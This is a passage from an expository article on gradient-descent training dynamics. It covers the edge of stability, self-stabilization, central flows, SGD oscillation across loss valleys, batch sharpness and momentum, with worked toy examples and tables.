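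Q tends to grow with the number of training examples, which fits the finding that larger datasets cause more sharpening. In experiments, the model also reproduced the effects of depth, batch size and SGD's learning rate. Q helped predict the amount of sharpening in larger, nonlinear networks, although the proofs cover only the linear model.

Sharpness can also rise without any growth in the weights' influence on the output. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in their two-unit ReLU classifier, for certain starting weights, the sharpness rises at every step until it passes 2/η. It rises because the outputs move from large values towards zero, where the logistic loss is most curved. The reverse of this process causes the late fall in sharpness under cross-entropy. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) describes a further mechanism, which requires labels that are noisier in some directions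 than in others. Its effect vanishes without mini-batch noise, so it cannot explain the full-batch results.

How the sharpness rises seems to depend mainly on the network and the task. In Lee and Lee's experiments, the choice of optimizer hardly affected the sharpness curve below the threshold, but each of the three architectures gave a different curve. They also point out that progressive sharpening does not always occur. For instance, there is no rise if η is so large that the sharpness settles below its initial value.

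Progressive sharpening still has no general explanation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) notes that theorists have proved it occurs in deep linear networks, but that nobody has a quantitative account of it for realistic nonlinear ones. The paper lists as an open problem whether the rise in sharpness comes from specific properties of the architecture or of the data. Researchers understand much better why the rise stops at 2/η.

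## Why unstable training does not diverge

On a quadratic loss, an oscillation that starts to grow keeps growing. In neural networks, it grows for a while and then dies down, because the oscillation lowers the sharpness that caused it. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) explained this feedback in *Self-Stabilization*. Cohen and colleagues used the same feedback in their later paper on central flows to derive a smooth path that training follows on average, even though individual steps jump from side to side.

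### One cycle in a vision transformer

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the process with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. They trained it by full-batch gradient descent on part of CIFAR-10, with squared-error loss and η = 0.01, so the stability threshold was 200.

The sharpness reached the threshold of 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector of the Hessian, and the oscillation grew until the loss went up. The sharpness then fell quickly to below 200. The oscillation shrank, the loss came back down, and the sharpness began to climb again, which started the next cycle. Only one eigenvalue was at the threshold until about step 3,600, when a second reached it and the weights began to oscillate in two directions. Later in the run, three eigenvalues were at the threshold.

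A quadratic approximation explains why the oscillation grows and later decays, but not why the sharpness falls in between. This fall resembles a catapult in the two-layer linear network, except that it happens repeatedly because progressive sharpening keeps raising the sharpness again.

### The third-order term

Suppose the weights are oscillating around a point w̄. Let u be the top eigenvector there, with length 1, and let x be the current displacement along it. Expanding the gradient around w̄ gives

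∇L(w̄ + xu) = ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S + …

Here S is the sharpness at w̄, and ∇S is its gradient.

The first term is the gradient that training would follow without oscillation. The second pushes the weights back towards w̄ and past it, producing the oscillation that a quadratic predicts. The third comes from the third derivatives of the loss. The curvature along u is uᵀHu, where H is the Hessian, and this equals S. Moving a distance x along u adds ½x² times the gradient of that curvature to the loss gradient, and the gradient of the curvature is ∇S as long as the top eigenvalue is unique.

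A training step multiplies the whole expression by −η, so the third term moves the weights by −½ηx²∇S. This is a step of gradient descent on the sharpness, with learning rate ½ηx². Because x is squared, jumps to either side lower the sharpness, whereas the second term nearly cancels over two steps. The effect stays tiny until the oscillation is large, which is why the sharpness falls so abruptly.

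A loss with two weights is enough to reproduce the cycle:

L(x, y) = ½yx² + 2(30 − y)

The line x = 0 is the floor of a valley, and the curvature across the valley is y. The loss along the floor falls as y rises, so training makes the valley sharper as it makes progress. With η = 0.1, the threshold is 20 and the updates are

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − 0.1yₜ)xₜ

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + 0.2 − 0.05xₜ²

Starting from x = 0.5 and y = 20, gradient descent gives:

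| Step | Sharpness on the valley floor, y | Size of x | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0.50 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 20.9 | 0.60 | 21.9 |
| 10 | 21.8 | 1.10 | 29.6 |
| 14 | 22.2 | 2.25 | 72.0 |
| 17 | 21.6 | 3.95 | 185.3 |
| 20 | 19.1 | 5.10 | 270.1 |
| 22 | 17.1 | 3.70 | 142.8 |
| 24 | 16.5 | 1.74 | 52.0 |
| 28 | 17.0 | 0.34 | 26.9 |

The sharpness stops rising once |x| exceeds 2, because 0.05x² then exceeds 0.2. But the oscillation keeps growing until the sharpness is back below 20, and by then x has reached 5.1. The large oscillation pushes the sharpness further down, to 16.5, before dying away.

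Damian and colleagues derive the same kind of equations for a general loss. Let y now stand for the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Let α = −∇L·∇S, which measures how fast ordinary training raises the sharpness, and let β = ‖∇S‖². Then

xₜ₊₁ ≈ −(1 + ηyₜ)xₜ

yₜ₊₁ ≈ yₜ + η(α − ½βxₜ²)

In the two-weight example, α is 2 and β is 1. The two forces on the sharpness balance when x² = 2α/β. Damian and colleagues compare the system to a predator-prey model because high sharpness makes the oscillation grow, and a large oscillation then reduces the sharpness.

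The cycle is larger if the oscillation is very small when the sharpness crosses the threshold, because the sharpness rises for longer before the oscillation is large enough to push it down. Suppose the threshold is 200 and ordinary training raises the sharpness by 0.5 per step. In the continuous-time version of the equations, the sharpness swings between about 187 and 213 if the oscillation starts at a tenth of its balanced size, and between about 180 and 220 if it starts at a hundredth.

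These continuous-time cycles repeat forever at the same size. In the two-weight example, the cycles grow because x has shrunk to about 0.02 by the time y returns to 20. In real networks, they usually shrink as long as only one eigenvalue is at the threshold. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) shows that a large enough x³ term in a loss of this kind makes the cycles die down, but leaves open which property of neural networks has this effect.

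### Deriving the central flow

The exact path of an oscillating run is hard to predict, especially when several directions oscillate and affect one another. Cohen and colleagues argue that for most purposes only the average path matters. They define the central flow as a differential equation for that path.

For one unstable direction, write the weights as wₜ = w̄ₜ + xₜu, where w̄ₜ is now the average of the weights over nearby steps. The average of x is then zero. Call the average of x² the variance, σ². Averaging the expanded gradient removes the second term and leaves

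average gradient ≈ ∇L(w̄) + ½σ²∇S(w̄)

The averaged weights therefore follow approximately

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where t counts steps. This is gradient flow with an added penalty on sharpness, and the size of the penalty depends on the unknown σ².

To find σ², Cohen and colleagues use the observation that the sharpness stays near 2/η. By the chain rule, the sharpness changes along the flow at the rate

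dS/dt = ∇S·(dw/dt) = η(−∇L·∇S − ½σ²‖∇S‖²)

Setting this to zero gives

σ² = −2∇L·∇S/‖∇S‖²

which is the balance point 2α/β again. Putting it back into the flow gives

dw/dt = −η(∇L − (∇L·∇S/‖∇S‖²)∇S)

The expression in brackets is the gradient minus its component along ∇S, so the central flow is gradient flow with the part that would raise the sharpness projected out. The projection applies only while the sharpness is at 2/η and gradient flow would raise it further. Otherwise σ² is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow.

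In the two-weight example, ∇S points along the valley floor, so the projection removes all movement and the central flow stops at y = 20. In a network with millions of weights, the projection removes movement in only one direction, so the flow can still make progress in the others.

When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, the covariance matrix Σ of the oscillations replaces σ². Cohen and colleagues require Σ to be a valid covariance matrix, to involve only directions whose curvature is 2/η, and to keep the curvature from rising past 2/η in any direction. Only one matrix meets all three conditions, and they find it by solving a convex optimization problem. They also derive a central flow for RMSProp, an optimizer that rescales its steps.

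### How well it predicts training

In the vision transformer run, gradient descent stayed close to the central flow but moved far from gradient flow. It was briefly closer to gradient flow just after the sharpness reached 200, because the central flow starts to hold the sharpness down immediately, while gradient descent does so only after the oscillation has grown. Damian and colleagues compared gradient descent with a discrete version of the same constrained path in two small networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a two-layer transformer trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Gradient descent's distance from gradient flow grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, but its distance from the constrained path stayed small.

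The central flow also predicts the size of the oscillations. In the vision transformer, the predicted variance σ² matched the measured variance when one direction was oscillating. When three directions were oscillating, the three eigenvalues of Σ matched the variances along the corresponding directions, even though the oscillations looked erratic. This is strong evidence for the derivation, since Cohen and colleagues did not fit Σ to the measured oscillations.

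An oscillation with variance σ² along a direction of curvature 2/η adds σ²/η to the average training loss, which should therefore be about L(w̄) + σ²/η. In the two-weight example, with y held at 20, the loss on the valley floor is 20 and a balanced oscillation adds 40. For the vision transformer, this prediction closely matched the smoothed loss curve. Cohen and colleagues got similar results with several other architectures.

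Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, found that the sharpness of gradient descent settles somewhat above 2/η once several eigenvalues have reached that threshold. The central flow misses this because it never lets the sharpness exceed 2/η. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* similarly reports that, in a small transformer, several eigenvalues lay 5% to 14% above 2/η without causing divergence, while the curvature along the actual step equalled 2/η.

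Berthier explains why the fluctuations persist in this situation. With one unstable direction, a steady oscillation of the right size can hold the sharpness at 2/η, and the cycles can settle into that oscillation. Holding two eigenvalues there generally requires oscillation that, averaged over time, spreads over two directions. But at any moment the weights oscillate along a single line, so the line or the size of the oscillation has to keep changing. In one of Berthier's runs, a small network trained on part of CIFAR-10, the fluctuations shrank while one eigenvalue was at the threshold and grew again when a second reached it.

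Cohen and colleagues found that the approximation also becomes less accurate as the learning rate grows very large. Higher-order terms can make Σ slightly wrong, so that errors build up over a long run, and a large loss spike can make the prediction inaccurate. The last two problems were more common with cross-entropy than with squared error. The derivation also uses third derivatives of the loss, which don't exist everywhere in networks built from ReLU units. The evidence comes from full-batch training, mostly of small networks on small datasets, so it does not show how well the approach would work for large models trained on mini-batches.

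### A smooth path, but a different one

At the edge of stability, training leaves the gradient flow, and the gap keeps growing. But the averaged weights follow a different smooth path, which depends only on the loss near the current weights and on η.

The loss also falls steadily along this path. If θ is the angle between ∇L and ∇S, the central flow for one unstable direction changes the loss at the rate

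dL/dt = −η‖∇L‖² sin²θ

Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss never rises along the central flow, however many directions are unstable. The uneven loss curve of a real run is therefore the sum of the loss along the central flow, which falls steadily, and a part due to the oscillations.

The factor sin²θ means that the projection slows progress. Where the two gradients are nearly parallel, the projection removes most of the gradient. A larger η moves the weights faster along the flow, but it also lowers 2/η, which keeps the flow out of more of the landscape. This can change where training ends, since gradient flow could continue into sharper regions that the central flow cannot enter.

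Loss falls steadily along the central flow, as it does along gradient flow, so the central flow cannot cross a ridge higher than its starting point. Wherever it closely tracks gradient descent, it therefore provides a path of steadily falling loss from the same starting point to nearly the same weights. Spikes in the loss are then not evidence that training has crossed a barrier. This argument is weakest for very large spikes, where a crossing is most plausible, because such spikes make the central flow inaccurate.

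Marion's results support the view that spikes are a side effect. Edge Flow replaces the oscillating weights with three quantities that change smoothly: the centre of the oscillation, its direction and its size x. The centre follows the average of the gradients at the two ends of the oscillation, the direction turns towards the top eigenvector, and the size obeys

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

with time measured as the number of steps multiplied by η. Nothing in these equations fixes the sharpness at 2/η, but it ends up near that value through the same feedback as in gradient descent. Unlike the central flow, Edge Flow also reproduces the way the sharpness overshoots the threshold and swings back.

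Marion simulated the equations for a small network, first with one update of the centre per training step and then with eight shorter ones. The shorter updates suppressed the loss spikes without changing how the sharpness stabilized. Starting with a larger oscillation also reduced the spikes, as one would expect from the predator–prey equations. Marion proposes that adding a little noise along the top eigenvector might make large training runs more stable, but did not test this at scale.

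### What theorists have proved

Cohen (2026), in *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, calls the central flow derivation non-rigorous. The averaging step assumes that the oscillation is much faster than everything else, and the value of σ² comes from the observation that the sharpness stays near 2/η. Existing theorems cover narrower situations.

The main theorem in Damian and colleagues applies to general losses if ordinary training keeps pushing the sharpness up, only one eigenvalue can be near 2/η, and the higher derivatives are well behaved. Their equations then predict the loss, the sharpness and the weights, with small errors, for a number of steps proportional to 1/(η√α). One cycle also takes on the order of 1/(η√α) steps, so the theorem covers a few cycles but not a whole training run. Damian and colleagues checked many of the conditions numerically. One condition failed in some experiments,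 especially with logistic loss, and they devised a more general version of the equations for those cases.

Other theorems concern training that is already close to a minimum. Mulayoff and Stich (2026), in *On the Stability of Nonlinear Dynamics in GD and SGD*, study when gradient descent can oscillate stably around a minimum that is too sharp for it to settle in. For a loss f with one weight, the condition is that

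3(f‴)² − f⁗f″ > 0

at the minimum, where the primes count derivatives. If it holds and η is slightly above 2/f″, gradient descent can jump back and forth between two points forever without diverging. On a quadratic the expression is zero, so the condition fails. On f(z) = 1 − cos z it equals 1 at z = 0, where the curvature is 1 and the threshold for η is therefore 2. With η = 2.1, gradient descent started near zero ends up alternating between about 0.54 and −0.54. Mulayoff and Stich prove a version for many weights, but it requires an isolated minimum, and large networks usually have continuous sets of minima.

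A continuous set of minima gives training somewhere to go. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, studies losses of the form l(xy), whose minima lie along a hyperbola. If l satisfies the same condition at its minimum, and η is small, gradient descent that starts near a minimum slightly too sharp for it drifts along the hyperbola towards lower sharpness and converges. If the starting sharpness is far enough above the threshold, the final sharpness is approximately

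2/η − 3(l″)⁴η/(3(l‴)² − l⁗l″)

For the loss (x²y² − 1)², this is 2/η − 8η, or 199.92 when η = 0.01. The result also covers two-class cross-entropy, but not plain squared error, ½(xy − a)², for which the denominator is zero. That fits the earlier finding that two-layer linear networks trained with squared error end well below the threshold, while some deeper ones end just under it.

A second paper by Gan, *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026), extends the argument to losses with any number of weights. The theorem applies near a continuous set of minima where the top eigenvalue is unique and the curvature is positive in every direction leading away from the set. It concerns a minimum in this set where the many-weight version of the Mulayoff–Stich condition holds and the sharpness changes along the set. If η is exactly 2 divided by the sharpness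 at that minimum, gradient descent from any starting point close enough to it converges to some minimum in the set. Measurements suggest that practical networks satisfy the condition, but Gan notes that nobody can yet explain why.

These results about minima do not describe the long middle of training, when the loss is still high and its gradient keeps pushing the sharpness up. Without that push, the edge of stability does not last. Berthier points out that a related analysis, *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold* (2026), covers cases where the weights drift towards flatter minima and then settle.

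Berthier comes closest to a theory of the middle of training. Berthier keeps η fixed, whereas the usual justification of gradient flow lets η shrink to zero, which sends 2/η to infinity, so training never reaches it. The loss is written as g + εh, where g is a steep valley, h is a gentle slope along its floor and ε is a small number. As ε shrinks, the motion separates into three timescales. The weights cross the valley at every step, a cycle of self-stabilization takes on the order of 1/√ε steps, and progress along the floor takes on the order of 1/ε. If ε is 0.0001, these are roughly 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. In this limit the central flow describes the path along the floor, and the cycles become small corrections around it.

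The calculation uses a standard method for problems with several timescales, but it doesn't bound the errors, so Berthier presents the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence. It also assumes that the sharpness stays at or below 2/η in the limit, which can fail if nothing disturbs the weights in the sharp direction. In one of Berthier's examples, the oscillation became tiny before the sharpness reached the threshold, so the sharpness rose far above 2/η before the oscillation grew enough to counter it. The oscillation then grew so violently that training diverged. Berthier conjectures that the central flow is accurate only if something keeps pushing the weights across the valley, such as a sideways slope, noise or rounding errors.

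## Mini-batch training: bouncing between valley walls

Both mini-batch noise and steps that are too long for the curvature make SGD oscillate, so its oscillations are harder to interpret than those of full-batch training. *A Walk with SGD* (Xing, Arpit and colleagues, 2018) measured the loss at points between one step and the next. It concluded that SGD jumps between the walls of a valley, high enough above the valley floor to pass over barriers there. If so, oscillation would let training escape confinement. However, the measurements support the claim that SGD jumps between walls much better than the claim that it passes over barriers.

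### The loss between two steps

Xing and colleagues trained several image classifiers with SGD without momentum. The main one was VGG-11, a small version of VGG, trained on CIFAR-10 with η = 0.1 and batches of 100 images. For each update, they computed the loss at ten evenly spaced points on the line segment from the old weights to the new ones. They used the whole training set, so the measurements show the loss landscape without batch noise.

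With full-batch gradient descent, the loss along each segment dipped in the middle from about step 15, and successive gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions. Training was therefore jumping back and forth across a valley. The lowest point on each segment, which Xing and colleagues call the valley floor, fell steadily from step to step.

With mini-batches, the loss still dipped between steps, but successive gradients were less directly opposed. After 40 steps, the weights were 1.7 from their starting point, compared with 1.4 for full-batch training. The valley floor now went up and down, which Xing and colleagues interpreted as barriers.

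They defined the height above the floor as the average loss at the two ends of a segment minus the lowest loss on it. Halving the learning rate lowered it throughout training:

| Network | η | Pass 1 through the data | Pass 10 | Pass 25 | Pass 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 0.1 | 0.0625 | 0.0199 | 0.0104 | 0.0025 |
| VGG-11 | 0.05 | 0.0102 | 0.0050 | 0.0035 | 0.0011 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.3 | 0.0380 | 0.0131 | 0.0094 | 0.0017 |
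| ResNet-56 | 0.15 | 0.0084 | 0.0034 | 0.0020 | 0.0013 |

### Is the far wall in another valley?

Two points lie in the same valley if the loss on the segment between them never exceeds the loss at the higher end. Xing and colleagues counted a barrier whenever some point on a segment had a higher loss than both ends. Each pass through the data took 450 steps. With VGG-11, SGD crossed no barriers in passes 1 and 10, 5 in pass 25 and 13 in pass 100. With ResNet-56, it crossed 0, 0, 2 and 23 in the same passes. The barriers for VGG-11 were low compared with the loss at the time. As Xing and colleagues point out, this contradicts the common belief that SGD escapes local minima by jumping over barriers.

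The evidence for barriers in the valley floor is weaker, because the "floor" joins the lowest points of separate segments, which lie on different lines. If training on the round bowl ½(x² + z²) visits (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in turn, the lowest losses on the three segments between these points are 0, 0.25 and 0. The measured floor rises and falls even though the bowl has no barriers.

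Even if the floor has barriers, height alone would not carry SGD over them. On a loss of the form ½ax² + g(y), the slope along the valley is g′(y) at every height. If the floor has a dip too wide for one step to clear, SGD gets stuck there however high it bounces. Plain SGD keeps no speed from one step to the next, so it can't turn height into speed as a rolling ball could.

Oscillation can help if the valley widens, because it pushes the weights towards lower curvature, as in self-stabilization. If the valley has floor height g(y) and curvature a(y) across it at position y, and the oscillation has variance σ², then y moves as if the floor height were g(y) + ½σ²a(y). If the valley widens quickly enough, this sum can fall even where g rises, which lets training get past the bump. The same push can move the weights along a level floor. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022)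 illustrates this with a small linear network, in which SGD bounces across a valley of global minima while drifting slowly along it.

Xing and colleagues also report a result that counts against their own interpretation. A run with a small learning rate stays closer to the valley floor, so it should run into the barriers and probably cross some of them, but they found that it did not. They suggest that SGD can usually find another direction to keep descending in.

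### The river valley

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar picture to explain an odd loss curve in language-model training. The paper studies a schedule that holds the learning rate constant for most of the run, then lowers it rapidly. During the constant phase, the loss is higher than under other schedules. It drops sharply once the learning rate starts to fall, and often ends up lower than under the other schedules.

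Wen and colleagues imagine a deep valley with a river at the bottom. They define the river as a curve on which the gradient points along the flattest eigenvector of the Hessian. That eigenvector gives the river direction, and the steep directions at right angles to it are the valley directions. The loss at a point is the loss on the river below plus the extra loss from being up on the valley side.

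The extra amount is easy to calculate for one valley direction with curvature a. If mini-batch noise with variance σ² adds to the gradient, the displacement x from the river follows

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηa)xₜ + η × noise

The variance V of x stops changing when V = (1 − ηa)²V + η²σ². Solving for V and multiplying by ½a gives

extra loss = ησ²/(2(2 − ηa))

When ηa is small, the extra loss from each valley direction is about ησ²/4 whatever the curvature, because SGD oscillates less widely in steeper directions. For a straight river, Wen and colleagues prove that the total extra loss is approximately proportional to η, to σ² and to the number of valley directions. The distance travelled along the river is proportional to η times the number of steps. A larger learning rate therefore makes faster progress along the river, but the extra loss from bouncing hides that progress.

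For example, take the loss 5x² + 2 − 0.1y, with σ² = 16, and start on the river at x = y = 0. The average losses are:

| Learning rate | After 500 steps | After 550 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 0.1 throughout | 2.30 | 2.25 |
| 0.1 for 500 steps, then 0.01 | 2.30 | 1.54 |

At step 500, the run with η = 0.1 looks worse, but the loss at the river below it has already fallen to 1.50. Cutting the learning rate lets the weights settle towards the river. Only 0.005 of the 0.76 drop in loss over the next 50 steps comes from further progress along the river.

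The curvature across this valley is 10, well below the stability thresholds of 20 and 200, so noise causes all the bouncing.

To test the picture, Wen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 language model with 124 million weights on web text. They kept the learning rate constant and compared the weights after 20 and 25 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The loss dipped along the straight line between them, so the model was still in the same valley 5 billion tokens later. In a second run, they lowered the learning rate over those 5 billion tokens, and the loss fell smoothly along the line, as expected if the weights were moving down a valley wall.

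Wen and colleagues think the valley shape comes from differences in how predictable text is. They study a toy language in which each city has its own mix of residents' names, and the model must predict a name from a city. At the best weights, the curvatures associated with a city add up to 1 − Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of residents with the i-th name. This is 0 if everyone has the same name and 0.9 if ten names are equally common. The loss is therefore flat in the directions associated with predictable cities and steeper in those associated with ambiguous ones. In this toy setting, the model mostly learns the predictable names during the constant phase and improves its probabilities for the uncertain ones during the decay phase.

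The claim that real networks have river valleys is still a conjecture. The theorems about SGD also assume a small learning rate and noise that acts only across the valley.

### Removing the sharpest directions

If SGD bounces across the valley but makes progress along it, removing the bouncing should not slow training. Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) tested this directly in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*

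They started from a finding by Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*. When a network learns to sort examples into k classes, about k eigenvalues of the Hessian are much larger than the rest, and the gradient soon lies almost entirely in the corresponding k directions. Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning might happen mostly within those directions.

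Song and colleagues trained three small networks with SGD: a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a transformer on 1,000 sentences labelled by sentiment. Once the gradient lay almost entirely in the k sharpest directions, they continued each run in three ways. One continuation used ordinary SGD, one kept only the part of each update in the sharpest directions, and one removed that part. They recalculated the directions at every step.

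The updates confined to the sharpest directions stopped reducing the loss and even slowly raised it. The updates without those directions reduced the loss as well as ordinary SGD did, although they left out most of each step. The loss still had room to fall at the time of the switch, when the convolutional network was only about 53% accurate on its training data and the transformer 69%.

Song and colleagues explain the result with the quadratic ½(1000x² + y²). Suppose noise has pushed the weights slightly off the valley floor, to x = 0.01 and y = 0.5. The gradient is (10, 0.5), which points almost exactly across the valley. But x contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while y contributes 0.125. Moving along x can therefore reduce the loss by at most 0.05, and the next noisy step puts some of that back. When Song and colleagues switched their networks to full-batch training with the same small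 learning rate, the gradient immediately stopped pointing in the sharpest directions, which confirms that noise was the cause.

They repeated the experiment with full-batch gradient descent at the edge of stability, using η = 0.1. Unstable oscillation makes the gradient point in the sharpest directions there, but the outcome was the same. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports a similar result for training in which several machines update separate copies of a model and then average them. In *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026), Deng, Liao and colleagues prove that on quadratics with very unequal curvatures, a range of step sizes makes the loss fall in the flat directions and rise in the sharp ones.

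These networks therefore don't reduce their loss by oscillating, but the oscillation does affect the curvature. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the sharpness rose faster when they removed the sharpest directions from the updates, and fell when they kept only those directions. *BSFA* (2025) similarly finds that rescaling the updates in the sharp directions mainly changes how stable training is, while rescaling the others changes its speed.

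Removing the oscillation can also destabilize training. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) left out the sharpest directions from the start of training. The networks often reached the same accuracy as with SGD, but they frequently diverged at larger learning rates, possibly because other directions became too sharp without oscillation to limit the curvature. Two runs with matching loss curves may also reach different solutions, so oscillation may still influence where training ends up.

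### Batch sharpness

Under SGD, the ordinary sharpness does not show whether training is at the edge of stability, because each step follows the loss of one mini-batch, and that loss has its own curvature. Let g_B and H_B be the gradient and Hessian of the loss on batch B. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, define batch sharpness as

E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²]

where E is the average over possible batches. This is the average curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, with more weight on batches that have larger gradients. (A later explainer, *Edge of (Stochastic) Stability made simple* (Beneventano, 2026), weights all batches equally.)

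The threshold for batch sharpness is again 2/η. To second order, a step changes the loss on its own batch by −η‖g_B‖² + ½η²g_BᵀH_Bg_B, which averages to zero when batch sharpness equals 2/η. Above that value, a step on average raises the loss on the batch used to compute it.

Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network, a five-layer convolutional network and a 14-layer ResNet on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. They also used a set of 32,000 images and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Batch sharpness typically rose to about 2/η and stayed there, whatever the learning rate and batch size. The ordinary sharpness levelled off at a lower value, especially with small batches. Andreyev and Beneventano call this regime the edge of stochastic stability.

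To show that the threshold matters, they changed the settings in the middle of a run. If noise alone causes the oscillation, a slightly larger learning rate should only widen it a little, but if training is at a real stability limit, it should trigger a catapult. Raising η or shrinking the batches did cause a catapult, but only after batch sharpness had reached 2/η. The ordinary sharpness was below both the old and the new threshold, so it could not have been used to predict the catapult. Lowering η or enlarging the batches started a new period of progressive sharpening. Catapults also happened without any change of settings, when SGD drew several unusually sharp batches in a row.

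These experiments are better evidence than the formula alone, because a batch sharpness above 2/η doesn't always mean training is failing. Suppose a model has one weight w and two training examples, with losses 15w² and 5w². The curvatures are 30 and 10, so the full loss has a curvature of 20. With one example per batch, batch sharpness is (30³ + 10³)/(30² + 10²) = 28. At η = 0.075, the threshold is about 26.7. On average, a step then raises the loss on its own example but lowers the full loss by 19%.

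The experiments covered only image classification with plain SGD, but *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) finds a similar regime with momentum.

### Why the ordinary sharpness stays lower

The two-example model shows one reason for the gap. The sharper example has the larger gradient, so it gets more weight in batch sharpness, which is 28 while the ordinary sharpness is 20. In the networks, the ordinary sharpness stopped rising once batch sharpness had reached 2/η. Larger batches resemble the full dataset more closely, so the gap shrinks as batch size grows.

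*SGD at the Edge of Stability* gives another explanation, based on self-stabilization. In the full-batch equations, each step multiplies the oscillation x by −(1 + ηy), where y is the sharpness minus 2/η. Mini-batch noise adds a random push with variance η²s², where s² is the variance of the gradient along the sharpest direction. The oscillation then keeps a constant average size only if y is negative, so that it shrinks a little between pushes. The average of x² must still equal 2α/β to stop the sharpness from rising, which gives

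y ≈ −ηβs²/(4α)

The sharpness therefore settles below 2/η by an amount proportional to the noise. With 2/η = 200 and batches of 50, the sharpness of a fully connected network settled at about 191, compared with 208 for full-batch training. For a convolutional network, the values were about 131 and 202. The formula predicts a gap below 2/η that is inversely proportional to batch size. In the fully connected network, the gap shrank somewhat faster, as the batch size to the power −1.27.

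Andreyev and Beneventano's results suggest that noise in the gradient does not fully explain why the sharpness settles below 2/η under SGD. No single power law fitted all their networks. When they added random noise to the gradient in full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness did not settle below 2/η. It settled below 2/η only when they gave the training examples random weights at each step, which makes the curvature vary as well as the gradient. They regard the level at which the sharpness settles as an open problem.

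That level also depends on the history of the run. When Andreyev and Beneventano lowered η partway through training, the sharpness rose, but not as high as it would have with the smaller η from the start.

### SGD can climb to a local maximum

The noise in SGD can even move it uphill to a local maximum of the loss and keep it there. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2021) constructs several problems where this happens.

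In the simplest case, the loss on an example is ½cw², where c is 1 or −2 with equal probability. The average loss is −w²/4, so w = 0 is a maximum, and full-batch gradient descent moves away from it. But with a learning rate of η = 0.8, SGD multiplies w by either 0.2 or 2.6 at each step. The product of these factors is 0.52, so w almost always shrinks in the long run, and SGD converges to the maximum. (The average of w over many runs grows by 40% per step, but only because of a few runs where c is −2 unusually often.) SGD converges to the maximum for any η between 0.5 and about 1.28, but escapes from it when η is below 0.5.

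Ziyin and colleagues then added w⁴/4 to the loss, which creates minima at about ±0.71 with a hump between them. With η = 0.8, none of their runs converged to either minimum, although many started near one. The runs gathered around the top of the hump. So SGD can leave a valley even in a one-weight problem, but here it climbs the hump without reaching a better solution on the other side.

They also tested a tiny network with two weights and the output w₂(w₁x)². The input is always 1, and the label is −1 or 2 with equal probability. With a learning rate of 0.001, the runs reached the lowest possible loss, 2.25. With a learning rate of 0.1, all 1,000 runs ended at a saddle point where both weights are zero and the loss is 2.5.

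Ziyin and colleagues describe these problems as "minimal and simplistic toy examples that are far from practice". In the one-weight problems, the two kinds of example have curvatures of opposite sign, and the noise vanishes exactly at the maximum, so nothing pushes SGD away once it arrives. They point out that deep networks may have similar noise where all the weights are zero. They also note that large networks often still have some negative curvature at the end of training. That would be equally consistent with training that had converged to a saddle point and training that had not yet escaped from one. The trap also depends on keeping the learning rate large, but most practical schedules lower it before training ends.

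## Momentum: speed carried from earlier steps

Plain SGD uses each gradient once. Most practical training adds momentum, which keeps a running sum of past gradients and moves the weights along that sum. Momentum can therefore carry the weights uphill even when the learning rate is small and there is no mini-batch noise.

The standard version, known as Polyak or heavy-ball momentum, dates from 1964. It keeps a velocity v, which starts at zero:

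vₜ₊₁ = βvₜ + ∇L(wₜ)

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηvₜ₊₁

The number β lies between 0 and 1 and is often 0.9. Setting it to 0 gives plain gradient descent. Writing out the sum shows that a gradient from k steps ago still counts with weight βᵏ, so at β = 0.9 a gradient keeps about a tenth of its weight after 22 steps. (Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, includes a similar average.)

With momentum, successive gradients that agree add up, and gradients that alternate in sign mostly cancel. This speeds up training in long, narrow valleys. *Why Momentum Really Works* (Goh, 2017) gives the best possible convergence rates on a quadratic. If the largest curvature is 100 times the smallest, well-tuned gradient descent multiplies the error by 0.98 per step in the long run, and well-tuned momentum multiplies it by 0.82. At those rates, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 115 steps without momentum and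 12 with it.

### Coasting uphill

Take β = 0.9 and a constant downhill slope. The velocity grows towards 1/(1 − β) = 10 times the gradient, so each iteration eventually moves the weights as far as ten plain steps. Now let the slope reverse, so that the ground rises as steeply as it fell. Measured in plain steps, the weights move as follows:

| Iteration after the reversal | Movement uphill | Total distance uphill |
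|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 14.2 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 21.9 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 23.7 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 24.3 |
| 7 | −0.4 | 23.9 |

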